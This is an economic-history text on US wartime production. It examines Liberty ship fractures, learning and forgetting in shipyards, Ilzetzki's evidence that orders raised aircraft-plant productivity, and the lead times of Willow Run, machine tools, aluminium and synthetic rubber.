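Lower quality also accounted for part of the reduction in hours per ship. On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* was lying in calm water at its outfitting dock in Portland, Oregon, when its deck and sides split behind the bridge with a noise heard a mile away. Only the bottom plating held. Ten other ships, eight of them standard Liberties, had already suffered dangerous fractures, though none within sight of a city.

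By June 1946, 103 Liberties had suffered at least one class I fracture, meaning a crack that sank the ship or endangered it. Another 291 had only class II fractures, which could grow into class I fractures. Together these ships made up about 15 percent of the fleet, and some cracked as many as five times. The share was higher at Calship, where 63 of 306 standard Liberties fractured, 19 of them with class I fractures.

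Investigators found a lot of bad welding. Charles E. Wilson of the War Production Board visited most of the yards after the *Schenectady* broke and reported poor supervision, poor workmanship and fraud. Some welders earned bonuses for fast work, and a few of them laid unfused electrodes and slugs of iron in the groove between two plates and ran a thin weld over the top. This was quick but left the joint weak. At Calship, poorly skilled welders passed their qualifying tests with plates that other people had welded. Automatic welding machines, which spread through the yards in late 1942, also produced defective joints.

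The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, also pressed the yards for speed. Early in 1942 it wrote to inspectors and yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more to the country than making them fully durable. Maritime Commission officials discussed the letter without objecting to it.

To test whether hastily built ships were more likely to fracture, Thompson estimated the probability of a fracture in each of Calship's 306 standard Liberties, controlling for how long the ship served and whether its keel was laid before or after the design changes of spring 1943. Ships that took fewer direct labour hours (hours worked on the ship itself) were more likely to crack. For a ship begun before May 1943 with two and a half years of service, the predicted probability rose from about zero at 1.25 million hours to almost one third at 350,000. The association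 remained when he also controlled for the date of keel laying and the ship's place in the production order.

These regressions use labour hours per ship, not days, so they show that ships built with less labour cracked more often, but not whether ships built in fewer weeks did. Ships with low hours could also have had more automatic welding. In that case the danger came from a new and poorly understood method, and a slower schedule alone would not have removed it.

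Later engineers put much more weight on the steel and the design. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel of the period turned brittle in the cold, so a crack could run through it almost instantly. Four of the fractures that drew attention in early 1943, including the *Schenectady*'s, happened between mid-January and the end of March. The Liberty's square hatch corners concentrated stress and gave cracks a place to start. In older, riveted ships, a crack tended to stop at the edge of a plate, which limited the damage, but a welded hull is effectively one piece of steel. The ore carrier *Belle Isle* split across its deck in February 1943, but the rivets on its side seams kept it in one piece.

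The two explanations can both be true, because a crack could start at a defective weld and then spread through steel that was brittle in the cold. Nearly all the early Liberties had brittle steel and square corners, so these explain why cracks were frequent and dangerous across the fleet. They don't explain why, among Calship's ships of the same design, those that took fewer hours to build cracked more often.

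The Maritime Commission's board of investigation funded more than thirty research projects, and the Commission ordered the design changes between February and April 1943. Thompson estimates that, at 350,000 hours per ship, the changes reduced the probability of a fracture from one third to about one tenth. The yards kept building quickly while they made them, which suggests that most of the risk came from correctable mistakes rather than from speed itself.

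Allowing for the fractures barely changes the productivity figures. Thompson assumed that a dangerous fracture cost two months of service and 150,000 hours of repair, and a lesser one a month and 50,000 hours. On those assumptions, the expected cost never exceeded 3 percent of the labour used to build Calship's first ship. That comparison understates the relative cost for later ships, which took less labour to build. For a ship that took 500,000 hours and had a one-in-three chance of fracturing, the expected cost is about 34,000 hours, or 7 percent of its own labour. The calculation also leaves out the lives and cargo lost when a hull broke at sea.

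### Did the yards forget?

If experience made yards more productive, they might also have lost some of it when trained workers left. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested this with data from the Liberty yards. Ordinary cumulative output counts a ship delivered two years ago as heavily as one delivered last month. They replaced it with a stock of experience that can decay:

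E(t) = λ · E(t−1) + q(t)

Here q is this month's output and λ is the share of last month's experience that survives. If λ is 1, E is cumulative output. If λ were 0.75, only about 3 percent of a stock of experience would remain after a year. The experience of a yard producing at a steady rate would level off at about four months' output, so its hours per ship would soon stop falling, however many ships it built. Argote and colleagues concluded that experience decayed rapidly and that cumulative output greatly overstates how long it lasts.

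They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the start, but that a yard gained nothing further from the others once it was in production. This is only partly consistent with the earlier evidence, since Vickery carried advice between working yards throughout the war.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, repeated the test with the archive data and found much smaller rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". His data let him control for changes in the type of ship a yard was building. A yard that switches to a harder ship needs more hours per ton, and a statistician who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the increase for lost skill. For example, Calship's hours per ship fluctuated abnormally in mid-1943, when the yard was building 30 emergency tankers, although its workers had not forgotten how to build freighters.

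The 2007 estimate looks more believable because it rests on better data and removes an obvious source of error. Egelman, Epple and colleagues, including two of the economists who first reported rapid forgetting, have since studied ten years of weekly records from a modern plant making high-technology components and found no evidence that knowledge decayed. The case for rapid forgetting in the yards is now weak, although one electronics plant can't settle what happened in a wartime shipyard, where turnover was far higher.

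### From hours to days

All of these studies explain output per worker, but the yards also finished ships sooner by using more labour on each ship per day. The worksheets that Thompson found give both measures for the four largest yards, counting days from keel laying to delivery. The last column shows the ratio of the first ship's build time to the last ship's, split into the two causes.

| Yard | Labour hours, first and last Liberty | Days, first and last Liberty | How many times faster |
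|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 and 475,000 | 273 and 48 | 5.7 (3.7 from fewer hours × 1.6 from more hours a day) |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 and 352,000 | 159 and 27 | 5.9 (3.3 × 1.8) |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 and 465,000 | 244 and 40 | 6.1 (2.6 × 2.4) |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 and 530,000 | 253 and 25 | 10.1 (2.0 × 5.1) |

The Oregon yard saved the least labour but the most time. Learning and equipment together halved its labour hours per ship, but studies of labour productivity cannot explain the further fivefold reduction in build days. The yard achieved that reduction by working on more of the ship at once, and partly by prefabricating parts before laying the keel.

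The equipment data show that missing equipment could lengthen a yard's lead time. Vickery told Congress in 1942 that it took "about a year to put a yard in and get really producing". In January 1942 the yard at South Portland, Maine, had four ships under construction but only five of its seven planned cranes, and only three of those worked. Much of its assembly area was unfinished or out of reach of a crane, which limited how much it could prefabricate. This was a capacity delay, which workers could not have overcome through practice.

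Workers at Calship laid the yard's twentieth keel on 14 January 1942 and delivered the ship after 157 days. They laid the next keel fifteen days later and delivered that ship after 119 days, about three weeks before the earlier one. Thompson infers that until late January some ways had only limited access to the prefabrication shops.

Building ships while the yard was still under construction took a great deal of extra labour but brought Calship's first delivery forward by about three months. Construction of the yard began on 10 January 1941, workers laid the first keel in May, and the yard delivered its first ship on 27 February 1942. If the managers had waited until late January 1942 to lay any keels, the first ship would have arrived at the end of May at the earliest, and only if a workforce that had never built a ship could match the 119-day build time.

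## Statistical studies of aircraft plants: pressure, capacity and method

Shipyards gained cranes and experience at the same time, so the effects of each are hard to separate in the records. Aircraft plants add another problem, because the government chose which plants got orders and preferred those it expected to deliver. A plant with a long production run and few hours per aircraft may have become efficient because of the run, or it may have been given the run because it was already efficient.

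The learning curve began as an observation about aircraft, which the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright described in 1936. The economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on it in 1962. In a passage that the Harvard economist Chodorow-Reich quotes in *Discussion* (2021), Arrow says the labour needed for the N-th airframe of a type is proportional to N^(−1/3), which is very nearly an 80 percent curve. Later studies, including Armen Alchian's in 1963, also measured how closely hours and cumulative output moved together, but this correlation cannot show which one caused the other.

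### Orders went to plants that were already good

Ethan Ilzetzki of the London School of Economics rebuilt the evidence from wartime archives. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) is the main account, and its working paper version (Ilzetzki 2023) describes the data most fully. Every aircraft manufacturer had to send a monthly report to the Army Air Forces, which audited the figures often because most contracts reimbursed costs. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 plant-model combinations that Ilzetzki calls production lines.

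Each plant reported how many hours of direct labour had gone into the last aircraft it delivered that month, including hours that other plants spent on its subassemblies. Ilzetzki could therefore measure productivity in aircraft per hour, which is the inverse of labour hours per unit, without using prices. He measured capital by the floor space in use. From these he calculated *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined:

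ln TFP = ln(aircraft) − ⅔ · ln(hours) − ⅓ · ln(floor space)

He also corrected for how intensively each plant used its building. His measure, *capital utilization*, is the hours worked as a share of the hours the plant would have worked if its busiest shift had run all 168 hours of the week. A plant with one 40-hour shift a week scores 24 percent. The median plant reached 52 percent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent before and after the war.

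These records confirm that more orders went to more efficient production lines. Lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months. In Ilzetzki's (2021) slides, *Learning by Necessity*, a traditional learning-curve regression estimates that 1 percent more cumulative output raises aircraft per hour by about 0.3 percent, close to Wright's figure. The estimated effect drops to 0.014 percent once the regression includes the line's past productivity. The traditional regression therefore can't measure how much practice contributed. Practice may still have mattered, because past productivity already reflects whatever a line had learned by then.

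### A reason for orders that had nothing to do with the plant

Ilzetzki used the changing needs of the war to find orders that rose for reasons unrelated to the plant receiving them. He sorted aircraft into six broad types: bombers, fighters, transports, trainers, communications aircraft and other specialized aircraft. He predicted each line's monthly output from the number of aircraft of the same type that all other plants were building that month. Economists call such a predictor an *instrument*.

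In August 1943, for example, American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and lost 60 of 376 aircraft. The Army Air Forces then became convinced that bombers needed fighter escorts all the way. Any extra work a fighter plant got as a result was not due to its own efficiency. The instrument excludes the choice between Boeing and Douglas for a bomber contract, where efficiency did matter.

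The regression tests whether, in the months after demand for one type of aircraft jumped, productivity grew faster on the lines building it than on lines building other types. It controls for permanent differences between lines, industry-wide improvements and each line's output over the previous six months. The method would fail if one type of aircraft attracted orders because it was becoming easier to build. Ilzetzki argues that this is unlikely, since a commander who needs bombers can't use fighters instead.

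### Half a percent for every one percent

In the published version, 1 percent more demand raised aircraft per labour hour by 0.51 percent twelve months later, and total factor productivity by 0.50 percent. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The estimate for total factor productivity was 0.2 percent in the 2021 slides and a third of a percent in the 2023 working paper. The effect is positive in all three versions, but this estimate has more than doubled since 2021, so the published number is best treated as approximate.

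The estimate is for small changes in demand. If it held for large ones, a line whose orders doubled would build about 40 percent more aircraft per hour of labour a year later. It could then double its output with about 40 percent more labour instead of 100 percent more.

A regression without the instrument gives only 0.03 percent for labour productivity, far below the estimate with the instrument. If the government favoured efficient plants, leaving out the instrument should instead exaggerate the effect of orders. Ilzetzki suggests that officials also steered work towards places with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive, which would lower the estimate without the instrument. Random variation in monthly deliveries would have the same effect. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is as well documented as the bias that the instrument was meant to remove.

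### Why a full plant has more to gain

Ilzetzki uses *learning by necessity* to describe his finding that productivity rose most in plants that were already close to full capacity. He argues that installing a better method requires tooling, disrupts production and takes management time, so a plant will do it only if the saving is large enough. The cost of running a building and its workers harder rises increasingly fast as the plant approaches its limit, because of overtime, wear and congestion.

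The following simplified example uses the cost formula from Ilzetzki's model, U / (1 − U), where U is the share of the week that the plant runs. A new method raises output per hour by a third, so the plant can make the same number of aircraft in three quarters of the time.

| | Quiet plant | Busy plant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the week in use, old method | 30% | 60% |
| Cost of running, old method | 0.43 | 1.50 |
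| Share of the week in use, new method | 22.5% | 45% |
| Cost of running, new method | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Saving from the new method | 0.14 | 0.68 |

If the new method costs 0.5 to install, only the busy plant will adopt it. Another 10 percent of orders would add 0.03 to the quiet plant's saving and 0.28 to the busy plant's, so the same increase in demand is far more likely to lead the busy plant to adopt the method.

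The estimates fit this pattern. After a year, 1 percent more demand raised aircraft per hour by 0.28 percent in plants with below-median utilization early in the war, and by 0.52 percent in plants above the median. The results for total factor productivity are almost the same. Plants in places with high wages or an official labour shortage also gained more.

Plants with spare capacity met new orders more by using it. The contrast with fuller plants is sharpest in an early draft, *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity* (Ilzetzki, 2020), in which plants with low utilization responded by raising it. In the published estimates these plants also became more productive, but by less than the fuller plants. Even the plants with low utilization were used more intensively than a normal peacetime plant.

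The evidence that pressure mattered most in full plants is weaker than the evidence that orders raised productivity at all. The plants with high utilization were also much older, averaging 137 months compared with 65, because the military kept ordering from its usual suppliers and filled their plants first. Ilzetzki finds a similar pattern when he controls for age, but his instrument then predicts orders very poorly. Its F-statistic is 3, and economists usually want at least 10. The effect also becomes statistically insignificant when he uses each plant's utilization a year earlier instead of its initial utilization.

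### What the plants changed

Before 1940 aircraft makers worked largely by hand and to order. A Ford executive who visited Consolidated's San Diego factory compared the work to tailoring a suit. Car makers had used interchangeable parts and assembly lines for decades, but aircraft firms insisted that these methods would not work for a product with hundreds of thousands of parts. The methods would also have cost too much at peacetime volumes. The plants therefore improved largely by adopting the car industry's existing methods once there were enough orders to justify them.

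Ilzetzki and his assistants searched newspapers and company reports for each plant's earliest mention of a new mass-production technique to measure the change. One report from October 1941 described a belt-conveyor line at the Martin company's Baltimore factories that had halved the hours on certain subassemblies. By the end of the war, nearly half of the plants had adopted at least one technique, and those plants averaged three. Plants that had produced more went on to adopt more techniques, but only if they had started the war with high utilization. This evidence is suggestive at best, since newspapers probably wrote more about old, well-known plants, which were also the ones with high utilization.

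Plants also sent more work out. For the median plant, the share of labour hours worked at feeder plants rose from about 10 percent to 30 percent after Pearl Harbor. Only plants at full capacity outsourced more when orders rose. The working paper estimates the difference at 10 percentage points of work hours for each 1 percent rise in demand. That can't be literally right, because a 10 percent rise in orders would then have emptied the plant, so only the direction of the estimate is informative. Outsourcing clearly helped plants find workers, but whether it saved labour is less certain. In a post-war Harvard study, many executives said that subcontracting had been more trouble than it was worth.

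Absence was the other problem managers tried to reduce. The median plant lost 5 percent of its hours to absence at the start of 1943 and 9 percent that December. More than a quarter of Boeing's workforce stayed away on the day after Christmas. Firms ran buses and nurseries, sent nurses to absent workers' homes and offered prizes for attendance. After new orders, absence rose less in plants that already had long working weeks, which Ilzetzki takes as a sign that these efforts worked. Better attendance raises throughput, but it has no direct effect on hours per aircraft, because the records count only hours worked.

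### Boeing's Seattle plant

The best evidence that method mattered more than individual practice comes from the B-17 heavy bomber. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* (1999) studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, and Ilzetzki summarizes the findings in his appendix. Aircraft per labour hour rose 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, while capital per worker rose 60 percent. With a capital share of one third, the extra capital accounts for a factor of about 1.2 in this 3.4-fold rise, leaving a factor of about 2.9 for everything else.

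Practice by individual workers can't explain much of the rise in output at Boeing's B-17 plant, because the workforce became less skilled. The craftsmen who had built the early B-17s joined the armed forces or became supervisors. Boeing replaced them with people who had never worked in a factory, including the first women it had ever hired for such jobs, and many of its workers left quickly. When the plant recorded its best performance, the newcomers had been there only a year or two. Hiring doesn't explain the higher output either, because the number of direct workers stayed at about 17,000 from February 1942.

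Mishina credits the control of production. Parts had been piling up on a crowded floor, so managers abolished the central stockroom for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins along the line. They also divided the subassembly area into many smaller sections, so that more people could work on one aircraft at once without getting in each other's way. Clearer illustrations and templates reduced mistakes by workers who couldn't read blueprints.

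These changes probably affected build time as well as labour hours. A part that waits ten days in a bin instead of forty leaves the plant thirty days sooner, even if nobody works on it any faster. Splitting bomber airframes into more sections let workers build the sections at the same time, as prefabrication did with Liberty ships.

Mishina calls the process "learning by stretching", because it happened in months when the plant faced record orders. He had no figures for utilization and used those peaks in orders as a sign of pressure. Ilzetzki's statistical work is partly a test of the same idea across the whole industry, and his appendix adds the histories of three other plants.

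| Plant and aircraft | Period | Aircraft per labour hour | Capital per worker | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle (B-17) | December 1941 to 1945 | 3.4 times | 1.6 times | Small stocks, more and smaller work sections |
| Douglas, Santa Monica (mainly A-20) | 1942 to 1945 | More than doubled | Fell, then recovered | Three-dimensional drawings that novices could read |
| North American, Kansas City (B-25) | Early 1943 to mid-1945 | Almost tripled | Nearly doubled | New manager, more subassembly, a shorter working week |
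| Bell, Marietta (B-29) | Early 1944 to 1945 | 7 times | More than halved | Line production, housing, transport and child care |

Marietta's figure is the largest partly because it is measured from the start of large-scale production, when the plant was least efficient. At Douglas the drawings also removed an organizational delay, because planners could use them to set up assembly lines faster and new workers needed less training to follow them. Ilzetzki chose these plants to illustrate his argument, so they are weak evidence of how often new methods failed.

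### Better methods or harder work

Chodorow-Reich, commenting on an early draft in January 2021, questioned whether anyone can separate a better method from harder use of the same plant. Adding a second shift is clearly harder use. Rearranging an assembly line to take up less floor, so that another crew can work alongside the first, could count as either, and so could a bonus for workers who fit doors faster. Ilzetzki corrects only for shifts, so some of his productivity gain may come from extra effort.

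The rearranged factory floor counts as an organizational gain under either name when we ask which delays organization can remove. The bonus differs because it relies on people working faster, and they may not be able to keep that up.

Chodorow-Reich also asked for a control for cumulative production, to distinguish the effect of pressure from ordinary learning by doing. The published version includes one, which lowers the estimate for aircraft per hour only from 0.51 to 0.42. But Ilzetzki concedes in the working paper that current and cumulative output move so closely together that he can't fully separate scale from experience. The results don't rule out learning by doing, and they are also consistent with plants that learned and forgot quickly.

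### Would it happen outside the war?

In an appendix, Ilzetzki considers several reasons why the result might be peculiar to the war. Patriotism seems to have helped modestly at most, since about 4 percent of aircraft workers quit each month and more than two million American workers went on strike in 1944. Price controls did not apply to aircraft. Quality is harder to check because no systematic inspection records survive, but the army and navy ran modification centres that adapted finished aircraft and repaired faults. Among the few centres that served a single plant, employment did not rise faster where the plant became more productive, so those plants don't seem to have been passing unfinished work along.

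Most contracts repaid a plant's costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft. Ilzetzki argues that this weakened the incentive to save, so the effect might be larger in peacetime, when a firm keeps more of what it saves. But these contracts are also a problem for his model, because a plant has little reason to install a new method just to avoid overtime if the government pays for the overtime. Managers were more likely responding to delivery schedules that they couldn't otherwise meet, and a peacetime customer rarely has that much power over a supplier.

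The most serious doubt is that aircraft making, a young industry whose average plant dated from 1934, may have been about to adopt mass production anyway, in which case the war only sped up the change. Ilzetzki points out that learning curves were about as steep in shipbuilding and trucks, which were more mature industries. This is only limited reassurance, because those estimates come from the kind of regression he criticizes, and none of them tests whether pressure mattered. An industry that already runs well-organized lines may have much less to gain from a surge in orders than the aircraft firms had in 1941.

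### The months the records leave out

Together, the studies make a good case that wartime orders caused plants to reorganize, and that reorganization cut the labour needed per aircraft by more than extra equipment alone could have. But most of the growth in output came from more people and more buildings. From January 1942, hours worked and floor space each grew by a factor of about 2.5, and the number of aircraft built by about 3.5. Productivity accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. It accounts for much more if output is measured by weight, because the average aircraft became heavier.

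The monthly reports begin once a plant is delivering aircraft. Ilzetzki also drops lines that made fewer than 100 aircraft or ran for less than six months. His results therefore leave out the lead time to first output, including the long start-ups of the bomber plants. They measure the hours people worked on each aircraft, not the days it spent in the factory.

When Douglas moved production of its C-54 transport to a new plant in Chicago, and when Consolidated's San Diego plant switched between models, aircraft per hour fell, and so did output. A firm that had learned to build an aircraft in one plant still had to relearn part of the job in another. Floor space increased about nine months after spending on buildings. New orders took up to a year to produce their full gain in productivity, so reorganizing an existing plant was not much faster than extending it.

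## Industry histories: how long plants and materials took

The aircraft plants' monthly reports don't include lead time to first output, so evidence on it comes from histories of individual plants and industries. The best-known wartime start-up was Willow Run, Ford's B-24 plant.

### Willow Run

In May 1940 Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year, and Ford broke ground at Willow Run eleven months later. Most of the dates below come from *Chronology*, a list of events at and around the plant. *Willow Run's Glory Days*, by Sherman and Shackman, is the source for the January 1941 visit, the start of production and the monthly output. The October 1940 meeting and the takeover proposal come from *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces.

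| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1940 | William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors working for the government, asks car makers to build parts for 12,000 bombers |
| January 1941 | Ford executives visit Consolidated, the company that designed the B-24, and propose a plant to build one an hour |
| 21 February 1941 | The Army Air Corps issues letters of intent to Ford |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
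| November 1941 | Production work begins |
| 10 September 1942 | The plant produces its first B-24 |
| January 1943 | Output is 31 aircraft in the month |
| June 1943 | Output is 190 in the month, and employment peaks at 42,506 |
| August–September 1943 | The Army Air Forces confront Ford over missed schedules, and some officers propose a government takeover |
| March 1944 | The plant produces 453 aircraft in 468 working hours |

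Ford took almost 19 months from the letters of intent to the first aircraft, and 37 months to reach one aircraft an hour. Work inside the building began only seven months after Ford broke ground. The first bomber took another ten months, and peak output another eighteen.

The date of Willow Run's peak output is uncertain. The Henry Ford museum's page *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports 453 aircraft in April 1944, while the Army Air Forces' history gives a peak of 428 in August. The higher figure may include some of the 1,893 kits of parts the plant made for other factories to assemble.

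The first problem was that nobody had a full description of the B-24. Brian Potter, in an essay excerpted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024), estimates that a handmade prewar plane cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car. Foremen kept much of the necessary information in their heads. Consolidated's drawings covered only about 80 percent of the B-24 and often contradicted each other, though Sherman and Shackman exaggerate when they write that the company had no blueprints. Ford replaced 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that newcomers to aircraft work could follow, which took four months according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*. Consolidated could have prevented this organizational delay by keeping complete drawings.

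The tooling took longer. Ford wanted to stamp parts in metal dies, as it did for cars, and the bomber needed more than 30,000 dies, about as many as eight or nine car model changes would require. Nine hundred people worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the main tools. They also redesigned parts to suit the machines. For example, Consolidated's landing-gear pivot had almost a hundred welds that each needed an X-ray, and Ford replaced it with three large castings. The Army kept changing the aircraft, and each change was expensive because the tools were so specialized.

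Housing was a third, largely avoidable problem. Ford and the government had expected workers to commute, but by early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within fifteen miles. That August the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions. The government had announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes in May. The War Production Board cut the plan to 2,500 in August, and in October the government switched to temporary buildings at the request of the United Auto Workers union. The first dormitories opened four months later, so building them took less time than officials had spent deciding what to build.

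Most of the workers had never built an aircraft, and Ford had to train them in classrooms at the plant. But a shortage of workers doesn't seem to have held output back. Employment was already 22,435 in June 1942, three months before the first bomber. By June 1944 it had fallen by a third from its peak, yet the plant averaged 333 bombers a month that year, far more than in June 1943. Part of the drop came from an April 1943 decision to move some work to subcontractors, whose workers aren't counted in the plant's figures.

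Opinions of Willow Run depended on what people compared it to. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war production toured the plant early in 1943 and judged that it compared favourably with any other aircraft plant. Officers at the Army Air Forces' Materiel Command compared it with its delivery schedule and proposed the takeover a few months later. The official history calls the venture "ultimately successful" and says the strongest criticism is perhaps how long it took. By the time Ford was planning for 650 bombers a month, the Army wanted the larger B-29 instead.

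### The usual schedule

Willow Run was not unusually slow. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives average times for plants that worked for the Army Air Forces, apparently measured from the start of construction or conversion.

| Project | Average months to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable aircraft) |
| Switching a working plant to another type of aircraft | 28 |
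| New engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expanding a working plant | 21 |

Willow Run produced its first bomber about 17 months after groundbreaking, slightly sooner than the average, and reached its peak after 35 months. The comparison is rough because a record month is not the same as full operation, and because the average includes fighter plants, which started faster than bomber plants. Ford's reputation for slowness comes in large part from the company's own publicity, such as Henry Ford's 1940 claim that he could produce 1,000 planes of a standard design per day.

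Plants took about twice as long as contemporaries forecast. When Knudsen first turned to the car makers, Time's *production fact fancy* forecast that the new plants would reach quantity production in a year, or perhaps 18 months. The average assembly plant took about that long just to finish its first acceptable aircraft.

Converting a factory to make engines took about as long as building a new one, because the special machinery took about as long to make as the building took to put up. A company with an empty factory still had to wait for the machines, so eliminating construction time would not have made the engines available much sooner.

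When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, no combat aircraft had come from the new plants authorized after June 1940 to build them. Enlarged older plants accounted for most production through the first year of the war, and twelve of them made more than half of all airframe weight from 1940 to 1944. In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 percent of capacity or less.

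### Who would pay for the plants

The first obstacle in the summer of 1940 was financial. On 28 June Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They feared rising costs, and they expected the tax rules to make them write off a new factory over 16 to 20 years, though the emergency might last only two. In the 100 days to 20 August, the government placed contracts for only 343 combat aircraft. Congress settled the matter in early October by replacing the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and letting companies write off new plants over five years.

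Private investors still weren't putting in enough money, so the government offered three kinds of help. A manufacturer could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, and own the plant. It could also borrow under a contract in which the government repaid the whole cost in up to five annual instalments and then normally took ownership. Most often, the government built the plant, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased it to a company to run. By February 1941, federal financing was almost ten times what private investors had put in.

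The government paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. About 61 percent of the spending under the Army Air Forces went to machinery and equipment, and 35 percent to buildings. The government also paid for failures, including a $23 million plant in New Orleans, run by the boatbuilder Higgins, that produced two transport aircraft before the war ended.

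This arrangement ended an organizational delay of more than three months, caused by a disagreement over who would bear the risk. The contracts for the four new bomber assembly plants that the government planned that autumn were not signed until February and March 1941.

### Machine tools and the car industry

Once the money was available, the expansion ran short of machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that cut and shape metal. The companies that made them were small and specialized and could not expand quickly. *The Production Record* lists engine makers, including Ford and Curtiss-Wright, that were behind on deliveries in the spring of 1941 because they lacked tools. The Air Corps had asked in October 1940 for a ban on exporting tools that could make aircraft, but the British and later the Russians needed them too. In 1942 the United States sent Britain 47,000 machine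 tools. After Pearl Harbor the government pooled common types of tools and assigned them to manufacturers. The aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed by the end of 1942, and by mid-1943 there was a substantial surplus.

American car factories already had a very large stock of machine tools. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Auto Workers, proposed using the factories' idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. The car companies replied that only 10 to 15 percent of their tools could make munitions, while the machine-tool industry and the unions said half could. In June 1942, with car production stopped, about 66 percent of the car industry's tools were being used for war work.

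That figure supports Reuther on the tools, but his plan was wrong about the aircraft. The Air Corps needed bombers more than fighters, and his plan assumed that designs would stay fixed long enough for mass production. Much of the war work was also truck production, which needed little conversion. Even so, the car makers' fear of losing sales to one another kept most of their tools on civilian work during 1941. In May 1941 the government ordered a 20 percent cut in car output, to start in August, and the companies used the interval to stockpile steel and build as many cars as they could. Passenger car production stopped after 31 January 1942. The industry finished most of its conversion within about five months, although the converted engine factories took much longer to reach full output.

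### Aluminium and the Controlled Materials Plan

Aluminium became the main worry as tools became easier to get, although some aircraft companies had been short of it from the start. In the summer of 1940 the Aluminum Company of America was the country's only producer, and government planners relied mostly on its figures. Their estimates were far too low, partly because the aircraft targets kept rising.

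American aluminium capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, which took more than building smelters. Smelting uses a lot of electricity, and much of the new supply came from dams on the Columbia River that the government had begun in 1933, during the Depression. A dam ordered in 1940 would have been finished too late for most of the war. Aircraft factories also needed the metal made into forgings, high-strength sheet and extrusions (long pieces with a fixed cross-section). Experiments with building aircraft from wood or steel instead were disappointing.

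The ordering system made the shortage worse. Military agencies ordered more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share, according to HistoryNet. Secretary of War Henry Stimson compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone".

Suppose mills can supply 100 tons of aluminium sheet a month and three contractors need 40 tons each. Each contractor orders 60 tons to be safe, and the agency backing it gives the order top priority. The mills then have orders for 180 tons, all equally urgent, and can't use the priority ratings to decide whom to supply. One contractor may end up with excess sheet and no extrusions, while another has the reverse, and neither can finish an aircraft.

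The Controlled Materials Plan replaced these priorities with fixed allotments of steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board estimated each quarter's supply of the three metals and divided it among the agencies, which passed their shares down to contractors and subcontractors. Total allotments could not exceed the supply, so an agency that wanted more aircraft had to give up something else. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had chaired the Army and Navy's joint munitions board, set up the plan after moving to the War Production Board, according to Time's *business struggle for power*.

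The plan dates from late 1942, and the Army Air Forces were not satisfied with the distribution of aluminium until it took effect in the second quarter of 1943. By then monthly aircraft output had been above the 50,000-a-year rate for several months, so the plan can't explain the steepest part of the expansion. It also did not end every shortage. When demand for B-29s jumped in early 1945, the Army Air Forces released 1,000 soldiers for 90 days to work in an aluminium plant in Tennessee.

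### Synthetic rubber and new shipyards

Rubber became scarce because Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about nine tenths of America's natural rubber. The country made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 but more than 700,000 in 1944. German chemists had developed the main type before the war, and American companies agreed in December 1941 to share their patents and technical knowledge. Firestone made the first bale of the standard wartime rubber in April 1942, but large-scale output needed new chemical plants and came only in 1943 and 1944. Much of the early butadiene, the main ingredient, came from grain alcohol, because the country already had distilleries and its refineries were busy with aviation fuel. Although the chemistry was known, it took two years to get from the decision to volume production, similar to the average for an aircraft engine plant.

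New shipyards delivered sooner. The Calship yard in Los Angeles handed over its first Liberty ship less than 14 months after construction of the yard began, compared with 18 months for an average aircraft assembly plant. Much of the difference was probably due to the product. A yard could start building a Liberty before the yard was finished, as Calship did, with steel plate, welding sets and whatever cranes had arrived. It didn't have to make thousands of special dies first.

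### Subcontractors, women and redesigned jobs

The aircraft companies also needed people and suppliers. Subcontracting gave them access to existing factories and workers, but many companies resisted it because they feared creating competitors. Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. Small manufacturers also often refused the work, because civilian business was good and less risky. Pearl Harbor and the cuts in civilian production ended most of this resistance. Subcontractors made about 30 percent of airframe weight during the war, and car companies built well over half of the engines.

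The number of people working on aircraft, including those at suppliers, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Many left soon after they started, so in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase employment by 1,000. Manufacturers began to fear a general labour shortage in late 1943, after the worst problems with tools and materials had eased. They had already hired from groups they had mostly excluded before, above all women, who eventually made up about 40 percent of the aircraft workforce. At its peak, Willow Run employed more than 15,000 women, about 35 percent of its staff.

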